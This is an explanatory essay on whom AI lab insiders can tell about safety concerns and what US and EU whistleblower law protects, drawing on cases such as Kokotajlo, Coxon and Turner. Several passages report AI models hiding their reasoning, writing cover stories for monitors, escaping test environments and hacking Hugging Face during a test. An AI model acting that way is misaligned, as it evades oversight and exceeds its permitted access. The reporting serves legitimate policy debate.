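# Whom an AI lab insider should tell about a safety concern: the public, civilian regulators or security agencies

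## What an insider can disclose, and to whom

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. An insider is a current or former employee, contractor, board member or outside evaluator with non-public knowledge of a lab's work. Disclosure means passing non-public information about a danger or wrongdoing to someone who might act on it, whether in a memo to a manager, a complaint to a state attorney general or a call to a reporter. These disclosures differ in their channel, which is the recipient together with the rules and procedures that govern what happens to the information next.

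An insider who reports a safety concern through a poorly chosen channel can lose their career without reducing the danger, and can also spread the dangerous knowledge that prompted the report.

### What insiders see

Outsiders learn most of what they know about a model after its release, when customers complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model a company uses only internally produces none of these signals. Regulators then depend on what the company chooses to tell them about the model.

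The internal version of a model is often riskier than the released one. Staff may work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let a model read the company's code, change it and start new training runs. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission work on site with live access to monitoring data. They describe AI oversight as circular, because it requires information that only oversight could compel companies to provide. An insider's disclosure is one way to supply that information.

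Some laws do cover what happens inside the labs. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks of internal use, but the summaries are confidential, omit the underlying test data and are not independently checked. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers report facts such as how long internal models run without a person steering them and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. An engineer on the right team could probably state either fact in a sentence.

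By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the companies. These people spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report for the news site Axios. They said that many employees no longer thought the companies could release the models safely, and that some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote out a cover story for the people monitoring them. An Anthropic spokesperson did not dispute that internal use carries risk, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

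Two months earlier, Mills (2026) had reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* on a backlog of cases, many of them not public, in which models bypassed guardrails, escaped test environments or otherwise misbehaved. The total is less alarming than it sounds, because some episodes came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour and most had caused no known harm. But outsiders mostly lack access to the companies' records, which they would need to tell the alarming cases from the routine ones.

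Not everyone with such access is an employee. Charnock and colleagues mention David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Whether the law should protect such people as it protects employees is still debated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) weighs the stronger accountability that broader coverage may bring against the burden of extra reporting channels on developers.

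### Five kinds of concern

What insiders report falls roughly into five kinds, with a good deal of overlap.

1. **A broken law.** In July 2024, as Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, recount, OpenAI employees complained that the company made staff obtain its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, in breach of securities rules.
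2. **A false safety claim.** In a hypothetical from LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a lab's tests show that a model can guide someone through a bombing, and the lab issues false public statements about the results.
3. **A danger no law forbids.** LawAI also imagines a lab that releases a model after its own tests showed that, with a little coaxing, the model gives very effective help to someone making a biological weapon.
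4. **A weakness that lets outsiders steal a model.** Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the company's security against foreign threats "egregiously insufficient", as UntoldMag recounts, and pointed to its protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
5. **Misuse by a government itself.** AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a collection of cases by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, includes the Pentagon's request that Anthropic remove restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from a $200 million contract, which worried some of the company's engineers.

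The kind of concern narrows the choice of recipient. If a law has been broken, there is usually an authority responsible for enforcing it, and US whistleblower statutes most commonly protect reports of violations. A danger that no law forbids is harder to report. Some statutes protect a warning about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even when nobody has broken a law, but only a few states have adopted that standard, according to Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*. If the concern is a security weakness, a newspaper story may alert thieves to it before the company has fixed it. If the concern is a government's use of AI, the agency best able to understand the report may be the one accused in it.

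Because protection varies so much between kinds of concern, insiders have an incentive to present one kind as another. Wilson and colleagues explain that the OpenAI complaint did this by treating the company's failure to keep its public safety commitments as securities fraud, on the grounds that it misled investors. Employees could not make this argument against a lab that had made no such commitments, even if it built something equally dangerous.

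### The warning and the hazardous detail

An insider can often separate the warning that a danger exists from the hazardous detail, meaning anything that would itself help someone cause harm. In LawAI's bioweapon example, a few lines are enough for the warning to identify the model, state what the testers found, and say that the company released it anyway. The hazardous detail is the wording that got past the model's refusals and the answers it then gave, which the public doesn't need to see to debate the release.

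A trade secret is information that has commercial value because a company keeps it from competitors. Some trade secrets, such as a supplier list, may contain no hazardous detail. Companies often object that whistleblowing exposes trade secrets. LawAI takes this objection seriously, because a law that protected every disclosure would let a rival acquire model weights by hiring the right employee. Wilson and colleagues reply that the finding of a serious risk may not be a trade secret even where the testing method is. That seems right for most warnings.

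Charnock and colleagues propose much the same split for the companies' own reporting, with high-level summaries for the public and sensitive material for regulators and trusted third parties. They also raise a newer worry that misaligned models (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend), as well as human attackers, could use details of a lab's safeguards to evade them.

Separating a warning from its evidence has limits. A company can easily deny a warning given without evidence, and the recipient may be unable to judge it. The two are hardest to separate when the concern is a security flaw, because naming the unprotected system shows a thief where to look.

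### Telling the company first

Most insiders begin with their employer. All six named whistleblowers in AIWI's collection tried internal channels before going outside. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by a journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers, describes a familiar pattern in which they complain informally, generally more than once, then use the official channel, and go to the press only as a last resort.

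An insider has good reasons to raise a concern within the lab first. Managers can inspect the evidence without anyone breaching confidentiality, and they can fix a flaw faster than any outsider. The insider may also be wrong, and a colleague on another team may know of a safeguard that addresses the concern.

Internal reporting fails most clearly when the people receiving a complaint made the decision it concerns. Several of the employees who spoke to Mills thought executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. The design of the reporting channel can make this worse. Transformer noted in late 2025 that OpenAI's channel ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Ganz and Koch recommend a channel that answers to the board instead of executives or company lawyers and gives monthly updates to the person who reported.

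Many concerns never enter the channel. Interviews that AIWI describes in *Call on AI Companies* suggest that many lab employees do not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One employee quoted by Wilson and colleagues expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that staff may also censor themselves when everyone gains from a release or a rise in the company's value. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. A foreign employee who is dismissed can also lose their visa.

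Employees who report concerns internally can still face retaliation. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal reporters account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This does not mean that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting, because if the great majority of whistleblowers report internally, they will make up most of the retaliation cases even if each faces no greater risk.

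Disclosing a concern outside the company carries its own risks. Nondisclosure agreements, contracts that bar employees from sharing confidential information, discourage people from speaking even when a court would refuse to enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable, according to a finding by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, cited in Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try*. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The company said in a statement to CBS News that they had acted "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI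 parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Its stated objection was to how the researchers had shared the information, though whether they had passed on a warning matters a great deal for judging the case.

### The recipients outside

Three sorts of recipient remain once an insider looks beyond the company.

The public channel includes the press, open letters, resignation statements, social media and open testimony. One example is the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, in which current and former lab employees asked for freedom to voice safety concerns. A civilian regulator is a non-military public body that can receive reports and enforce rules, such as a state attorney general or the European Union's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models. Security agencies are intelligence, defence and related bodies that work largely in secret, such as the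 US National Security Agency and the Department of Defense.

Wilson and colleagues treat government as a single level between the employer and the public. That is too coarse for AI, where one government may be regulator, customer and military user at once.

An insider can also go through an intermediary, such as a lawyer, an outside evaluator or a legislator. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders put questions to independent experts anonymously and without revealing confidential information. LawAI explains that federal law gives immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. This immunity doesn't cover revealing a trade secret to an AI safety nonprofit.

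### Four questions for comparing them

A claim that a model deceives its monitors means little to an official who has never seen how such monitoring works. Ganz and Koch want every agency that receives AI disclosures to have technical expertise or ready access to it. Governments can acquire that expertise. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used those findings to strengthen their defences.

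Recipients differ in their power to act on a concern. A regulator may be able to investigate, fine or sue, though only within its legal powers. Newspapers have none of these powers and rely on readers, investors and legislators to apply pressure. Security agencies have resources that neither can match, but involving them may lead to securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Securitization can speed up action, but it can also move decisions about AI to places where few people are allowed to take part.

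*What will the recipient keep secret?* An insider usually wants to keep the hazardous detail and their own name secret but share the warning openly. Few recipients offer exactly that combination. Classification, a government's legal restriction on who may know or repeat information, can protect a dangerous method but also suppress the warning. The opposite risk is a leak, in which the contents or the insider's identity reach people the insider did not choose. Anonymity is also weaker than it looks. In one of AIWI's cases, from February 2026, OpenAI's security team gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees could have seen the leaked information in news stories.

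A recipient is accountable if someone can make it explain what it did with a report and impose consequences if it misused the report or failed to act on it. Ganz and Koch regard the belief that nothing will happen as the main deterrent to whistleblowing. They point to the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, which requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. They also want agencies to publish figures on the cases they receive and how those cases end. An agency that works in secret can publish much less. Courts, legislators and inspectors general (officials inside US agencies who investigate complaints about those agencies) have to check it instead, and how well they can do so depends on how much the agency lets them see.

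## Going public

An insider who warns the public through a newspaper story or a resignation post can't withdraw the warning or choose who sees it, and no reader has to act on it. How much readers pressure a company or a legislator depends a good deal on whether anyone can confirm what the insider said.

### OpenAI's exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its models grew more powerful. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. He then mentioned his choice on LessWrong, a public forum. Few others could have done so, because the agreement barred signatories from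 acknowledging that it existed.

Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, obtained the agreement and described it in an article on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so. Four days later Piper published company documents, some signed by Altman, that contained such provisions. OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the non-disparagement clause.

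In this case, going public achieved nearly everything an insider could want within about a week. The disclosure concerned a contract, which a reporter could obtain and a reader could understand without knowing anything about AI. Reporters could check Altman's account against documents bearing his signature. The documents contained no hazardous information, and OpenAI could fix the problem by sending a letter. But the disclosure did not help resolve the concern that had made Kokotajlo resign, which was how the company would handle far more capable models.

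### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former lab employees published the "Right to Warn" letter. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names. The group argued that ordinary whistleblower protection does not cover dangers that no law forbids. They asked the labs to give up non-disparagement clauses about risk, to set up an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to support a culture of open criticism. Their most far-reaching request was that companies not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

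The letter was an argument about who may speak, and it disclosed almost nothing about any model. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous hotline.

A more concrete disclosure came out alongside it. Kokotajlo told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's unreleased flagship model, in India without first getting approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied this, but after the article appeared it confirmed that the test had taken place before the board reviewed it. Verification by the press works best when, as here, an insider names an event, the reporter puts it to the company, and the company has to give an answer that other people with knowledge of the event can contradict.

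No law required the labs to grant the signatories' last request. The main federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect insiders who report concerns to officials or managers, but not those who take them to journalists.

### Coxon's resignation

Departing safety researchers kept issuing warnings over the next two years. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several more researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. Their posts drew modest attention compared with what followed. A blogger's tally in *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) puts Leike's post at 6 million views and that of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February, at about 1 million.

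Jacob Coxon was a 27-year-old researcher in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On 8 September 2026 he announced in a thread on X that he had left Anthropic, and that both it and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded calm in the press admitted to fear in private. The thread reached 169 million views in five days. According to paddo, The Wall Street Journal had published an interview with him 18 minutes before the thread, so he had evidently planned the release with at least one newspaper.

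Most of what Coxon said was opinion. The factual part was a claim about what other people believed, which they could confirm themselves. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making models pursue the goals their developers intend) at Anthropic, did so within hours. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his estimate that there is a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". In Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), a collection of such replies, Anna Wang of Anthropic calls Coxon's view a common sentiment among her peers there and at Google DeepMind, where she used to work.

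The replies provide some check on Coxon's claim, but a weaker one than their number suggests, because the respondents chose to answer and nobody surveyed those who stayed silent. The respondents also confirmed only that people hold the belief, not that it is true. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is the most useful part of the exchange because he was describing the state of work he leads.

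In an interview with Mills (2026), *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He had been there four months, two months too few for his shares to vest, and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI. In Osterhout (2026), *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised anyone could reach so definite a conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Bremmer had the length wrong and left out Coxon's earlier years at OpenAI, but a short stay does limit what a person can know about how a company makes decisions.

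In their formal replies, Anthropic told CBS that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went much further on CNN on 13 September, saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He had just published an essay on pacing AI development. As paddo points out, the two men agreed on the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had suggested that the labs might need a temporary ban on improving their models, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

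The public discussion of a slowdown led to a lawsuit that Coxon could hardly have foreseen. Within two weeks of his resignation, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI down. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they built the complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. Whatever its outcome, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage executives from answering the next warning so openly.

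### Testimony in New York

Coxon took his warning to the New York City Council on 5 October 2026. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) describes the hearing as the council's first with all 51 members since 2022. The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Coxon came voluntarily. Kokotajlo, who now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, and Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, testified remotely under subpoena. A subpoena can matter to a witness because confidentiality agreements commonly make an exception for testimony that the law compels.

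Coxon repeated that he thought loss of human control was more likely than not. He also said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. An investigator could test that claim by asking a lab for its code review records.

Turner was the most specific of the three. He told the council that he had tried to stop Google's contract with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. He said Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. He had already published this account in July, so the hearing added no new information but gave it a larger audience and a formal record.

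Kokotajlo spoke about an incident in which OpenAI's agents reached the open internet during an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said OpenAI took days to find out. He had left the company two years before the hack, so he spoke about it as an informed outsider.

The council could put company staff in the same room and question them, which a social media thread cannot do. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked each company to quantify the risk in the worst case, and none gave a number. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said that a 1% chance of catastrophe would be as unacceptable as 20%, and that developers should not train models without an extremely strong case that humans can keep control of them. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026). Dwyer's answer may prove more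 useful than Menin suggested, because OpenAI's critics can now ask to see that case whenever the company trains a new model. SpaceXAI sent nobody despite a subpoena, and Menin planned to go to court over it.

The council was weighing ten bills, one of which would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. A city has little power over companies that operate worldwide, and the federal government had shown no wish to step in. President Trump had dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax". Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that Menin also invited other lab employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". Approaching a legislator confidentially is not public disclosure, and it may suit an insider who has evidence but does not want to become as well known as Coxon.

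### Robinson, and the people who stayed

Two days before the hearing, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic explaining why he had quit OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough" and needed the rigour of a nuclear plant. His main argument, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays from TechCrunch, concerned OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its guardrails. He thought that this method guarantees periodic failures, which grow in scale as the models grow more capable.

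The passages that news outlets picked out are Robinson's judgements, and his main example, the Hugging Face hack, was already public. His judgements still deserve more weight than an outsider's opinion, because he had spent years deciding what OpenAI should write about the safety of its products. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The essay led to further coverage, including an NPR interview (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*), but nobody has traced an investigation or change of policy to it.

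Employees who stay may have more leverage than those who resign. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), drawing on an Axios report, describes researchers who publicly criticise their employers' decisions while still working for them. The labs compete so hard for this small group that some have pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and several have wide freedom to speak. Most insiders lack that protection, so an ordinary engineer who did the same would have to rely on the law.

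### What contracts and trade secret law forbid

Two kinds of contract limit what an insider can tell the public. A non-disparagement clause bars criticism of the company, including criticism based only on public facts, and a confidentiality agreement bars disclosure of non-public information, even when it is favorable. OpenAI backed away from its non-disparagement clauses in 2024, but Kokotajlo wrote at the time that he was still not completely free to speak, because he had accepted confidentiality obligations when he joined.

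A company that thinks a former employee has broken such a contract can seek damages or an order to stop them talking. It may not have to go to a public court, because many employment contracts send disputes to a private arbitrator. Meta used arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive who had written a critical memoir. Law360's *Facebook's Ex-Policy Director Sues Meta Over Gag Order* reports that she has since sued, arguing that Meta violated her right to free speech by using arbitration to stop her from disclosing misconduct.

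Trade secret law applies even to an insider who signed nothing on leaving. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company can sue a person who reveals a secret they had a duty to keep, and a court can award up to triple damages if the breach was wilful and malicious. The act's immunity covers telling an official or a lawyer in confidence but not telling a reporter, so an insider who goes public is safer leaving out the test results behind the warning.

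### When the law protects public disclosure

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who go public if they meet certain conditions. Usually, they must first report to an authority and may turn to the press only if the authority takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. They may go to the press immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. They may also skip the authority if reporting to it would risk retaliation or has little prospect of success, for instance because officials are colluding with the company or someone may destroy the evidence.

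An insider who meets these conditions is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. No employment contract can waive this right.

The directive covers only breaches of EU law in certain fields, including the AI Act since August 2026. Concealing a serious incident that a lab had to report would be such a breach. Coxon's complaint that companies are moving too fast towards something nobody can control would fit poorly, because he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any rule. Europe's protection for going public therefore depends on the insider having found a violation, or at least conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule.

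American law gives less protection to people who go public, though more than some of its critics suggest. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed its air marshals on a possible hijacking plot. Days later it cancelled their overnight missions from Las Vegas to save money. Robert MacLean, one of the marshals, thought this was dangerous and illegal. He complained to a supervisor and to the inspector general's office, and when that failed he told a reporter at MSNBC. The story angered members of Congress, and the TSA reversed the decision within a day. When it later learned that MacLean was the source, it fired him for disclosing sensitive security information.

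The Whistleblower Protection Act protects federal employees who disclose, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it does not generally require them to report to an official. It makes exceptions for disclosures "specifically prohibited by law" and for information that an executive order keeps secret for national defence or foreign affairs. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the government argued that the TSA's own secrecy regulations counted as law under the first exception. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two, holding that only a statute could prohibit a disclosure under that exception and that no statute had prohibited what MacLean told the press.

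US law has protected some public disclosures by federal employees for decades. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's July 2026 guide to drafting AI whistleblower laws therefore overstates its case when it calls such protection "unprecedented in the US". In the guide, Ganz and Koch accept that international best practice protects public disclosure when the danger is grave or wrongdoing goes unaddressed, but they advise against including this protection because they see no US precedent for it.

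US law rarely protects private employees, who make up nearly all AI insiders, when they take a concern to the press. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at public companies, did not cover two Boeing auditors who had gone to a Seattle newspaper. The exceptions are narrow. In 1982, for example, a federal court in Kansas ruled that the workplace safety law protected a worker who had spoken to a reporter.

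The guide's other recommendations would not protect disclosures to the press either. Ganz and Koch want the law to void confidentiality agreements and forced arbitration, but only where a statute already protects the disclosure. Their caution may be politically wise, since a bill that let employees give lab documents to newspapers would meet fierce opposition. The European model, in which employees go to an authority first except in emergencies, would answer some of the objections, and it deserved more consideration than Ganz and Koch give it.

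A few people who work on AI, such as federal employees who test models for the government, could cite MacLean's case if they warned the press of a danger. The case might not protect them if they disclosed a company's technical data, because the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, forbids federal employees to reveal such material without authorisation.

### Vague and alarmist warnings

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complains that Coxon offered no proof and no specific examples that the public or regulators could act on. Forlini wanted emails, screenshots, or an account of a moment when leaders saw the technology slipping out of control and ignored the signs. The obvious reply is that Coxon's contracts forbade sharing such material. A former employee who posted internal emails would risk a lawsuit, and OpenAI dismissed three researchers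 over confidential information that October, which shows that the labs do enforce their rules.

The reply is good in general but only partly convincing in Coxon's case. Confidentiality explains why he published no documents, but not why he described no incident. His own statement to Mills suggests a simpler reason, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety in the way he feared. Forlini's complaint is partly unfair, because she writes that he proposed no remedy when his thread raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models.

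Hamiel (2026) makes the cruder version of the charge of alarmism in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calling the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and suggesting that people inside the labs have absorbed it from their surroundings. The suggestion is rude, but it affects how much weight to give the agreement of Coxon's colleagues. If they all absorbed the belief from the same workplace culture, ten endorsements are not much better evidence than one.

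Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, sees good reasons to investigate catastrophic risks but objects to how warnings change when others repeat them. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. When a headline turns that into a date, readers take it for a forecast, which needs a defined event, stated assumptions and some account of what would change it. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate and meets none of those requirements. Insiders have little control over headlines, but they can at least separate what they saw from what they expect.

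Turner's testimony suggests how an insider can be specific without publishing a document. He named the recipient, length and subject of what he sent, and said what Google did while its staff were still reading it. Google can dispute each of those points, and a legislature with subpoena power can ask for the 25-page document.

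## Reporting to civilian officials under AI law

An insider's report to a civilian official may be a protected disclosure, which means the law forbids the employer to punish the insider for making it. American states and the European Union differ on who is protected and what they may report, so two engineers at one company could make the same report and only one would be protected from dismissal.

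### California

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It gives their employees two grounds for reporting.

An insider can report a broken law to civilian officials. California's Labor Code already protected any employee who reported a suspected violation to a government agency, but few safety laws applied to AI labs before SB 53. It prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires them to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. As the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, any employee who sees the company depart from its framework can now tell the attorney general. In 2024, OpenAI's staff had to present a similar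 complaint as securities fraud.

The other ground is danger, and it is much narrower. Only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can use it. That employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public "resulting from a catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

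- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition leaves out dangers that most people would want to hear about. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the definition excludes a risk of 49 deaths and might exclude a model that threatens hundreds of people through separate accidents. It also excludes a cyberattack of any size if a person directs the model to carry it out.

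Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members, corporate officers and all employees. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited protection to employees in risk roles. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee warned that, because the changes came so late, some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Scott Wiener, the senator behind the bill, later said he could not recall the details. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor, said companies had worried about insiders revealing proprietary information, and that his group had looked for a balance.

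Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an early supporter, complained that an employee would now need "a crystal ball" to know whether a risk was large enough, and the threshold can leave employees unsure. But the statute does not require anyone to have been injured. A covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic danger exists, so the San Francisco Public Press goes too far in reporting that the law does not protect warnings before harm occurs.

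It is still unclear who counts as a covered employee. The term could include everyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident, or it could mean only a few people on the safety team. Similar ambiguity has hurt financial whistleblowers. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI, that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act were dismissed, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed company.

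Employees whom the law does cover have a strong position in court. The statute, as published on FindLaw, requires them to show only that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can halt the retaliation while the case proceeds and award legal fees. But Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages, and the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000.

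California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a violation of SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the office has no clear mandate to intervene if an employee reports a danger but no violation.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after changes that brought it close to California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no heading on whistleblowers, and the state will rely on section 740 of its Labor Law, which covers every industry.

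For most insiders, New York's Section 740 is better than what California offers. It once protected only employees who could show an actual violation of law. Under the amendments described in Nixon Peabody's *New York expands protections for whistleblowers* (2021), a reasonable belief is enough, either that the employer is breaking the law or that its conduct, even if legal, poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The statute applies regardless of job title and does not require the danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths. It also covers former employees and many independent contractors.

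An employee can report to a supervisor or to a public body, which includes regulators, police, legislatures and elected local councils. Someone working in New York who accepted Julie Menin's invitation to speak to the City Council confidentially could therefore claim this protection. The law usually requires employees to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer first, with exceptions such as when there is an imminent and serious danger or when evidence is likely to be destroyed.

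According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the RAISE Act creates a specialised office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office will take reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from companies. It can write binding rules and pass reports to the attorney general. Fines under the act reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

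The incident channel suits accidents better than warnings, because most of the listed incidents involve a death or an injury. The Hugging Face hack, which injured nobody, would probably not count as a loss of control. One kind of incident that requires no injury is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An employee who saw a model write a cover story for its monitors, as staff described to Mills, might have something to report.

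### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that it is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The act's whistleblower section closely follows California's, with the same definition of "covered employee" and the same catastrophic-risk threshold. Employees may report to the attorney general, the state's emergency management agency, a federal authority or certain people inside the company.

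That section is weak on its own. The act does not list retaliation among the offences that carry a fine, and under another clause it creates no private right to sue. Illinois also left out the rules on evidence and court orders that help employees in California.

Illinois, like New York, has a broader general law that employees can use to get around these gaps. Its Whistleblower Act, in the section titled *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited*, protects any employee who tells a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The employee needs only a "good faith belief", which is easier to show than a reasonable one. Illinois therefore belongs with New York, which Tech Policy Press names as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of violations.

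SB 315 also adds a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that protects employees who disclose a violation of the new AI law. Unlike most of the surrounding provisions, this sentence does not specify a recipient, so a lawyer could argue that it covers disclosure to a newspaper. No court has ruled on this argument, and relying on it would be rash.

The act exempts employee reports from public-records requests, but it mistakenly refers to reports made under section 30, which is unrelated to whistleblowing. The whistleblower rules are in section 20. Other exemptions may well keep a report private, but the legislature should correct the section number.

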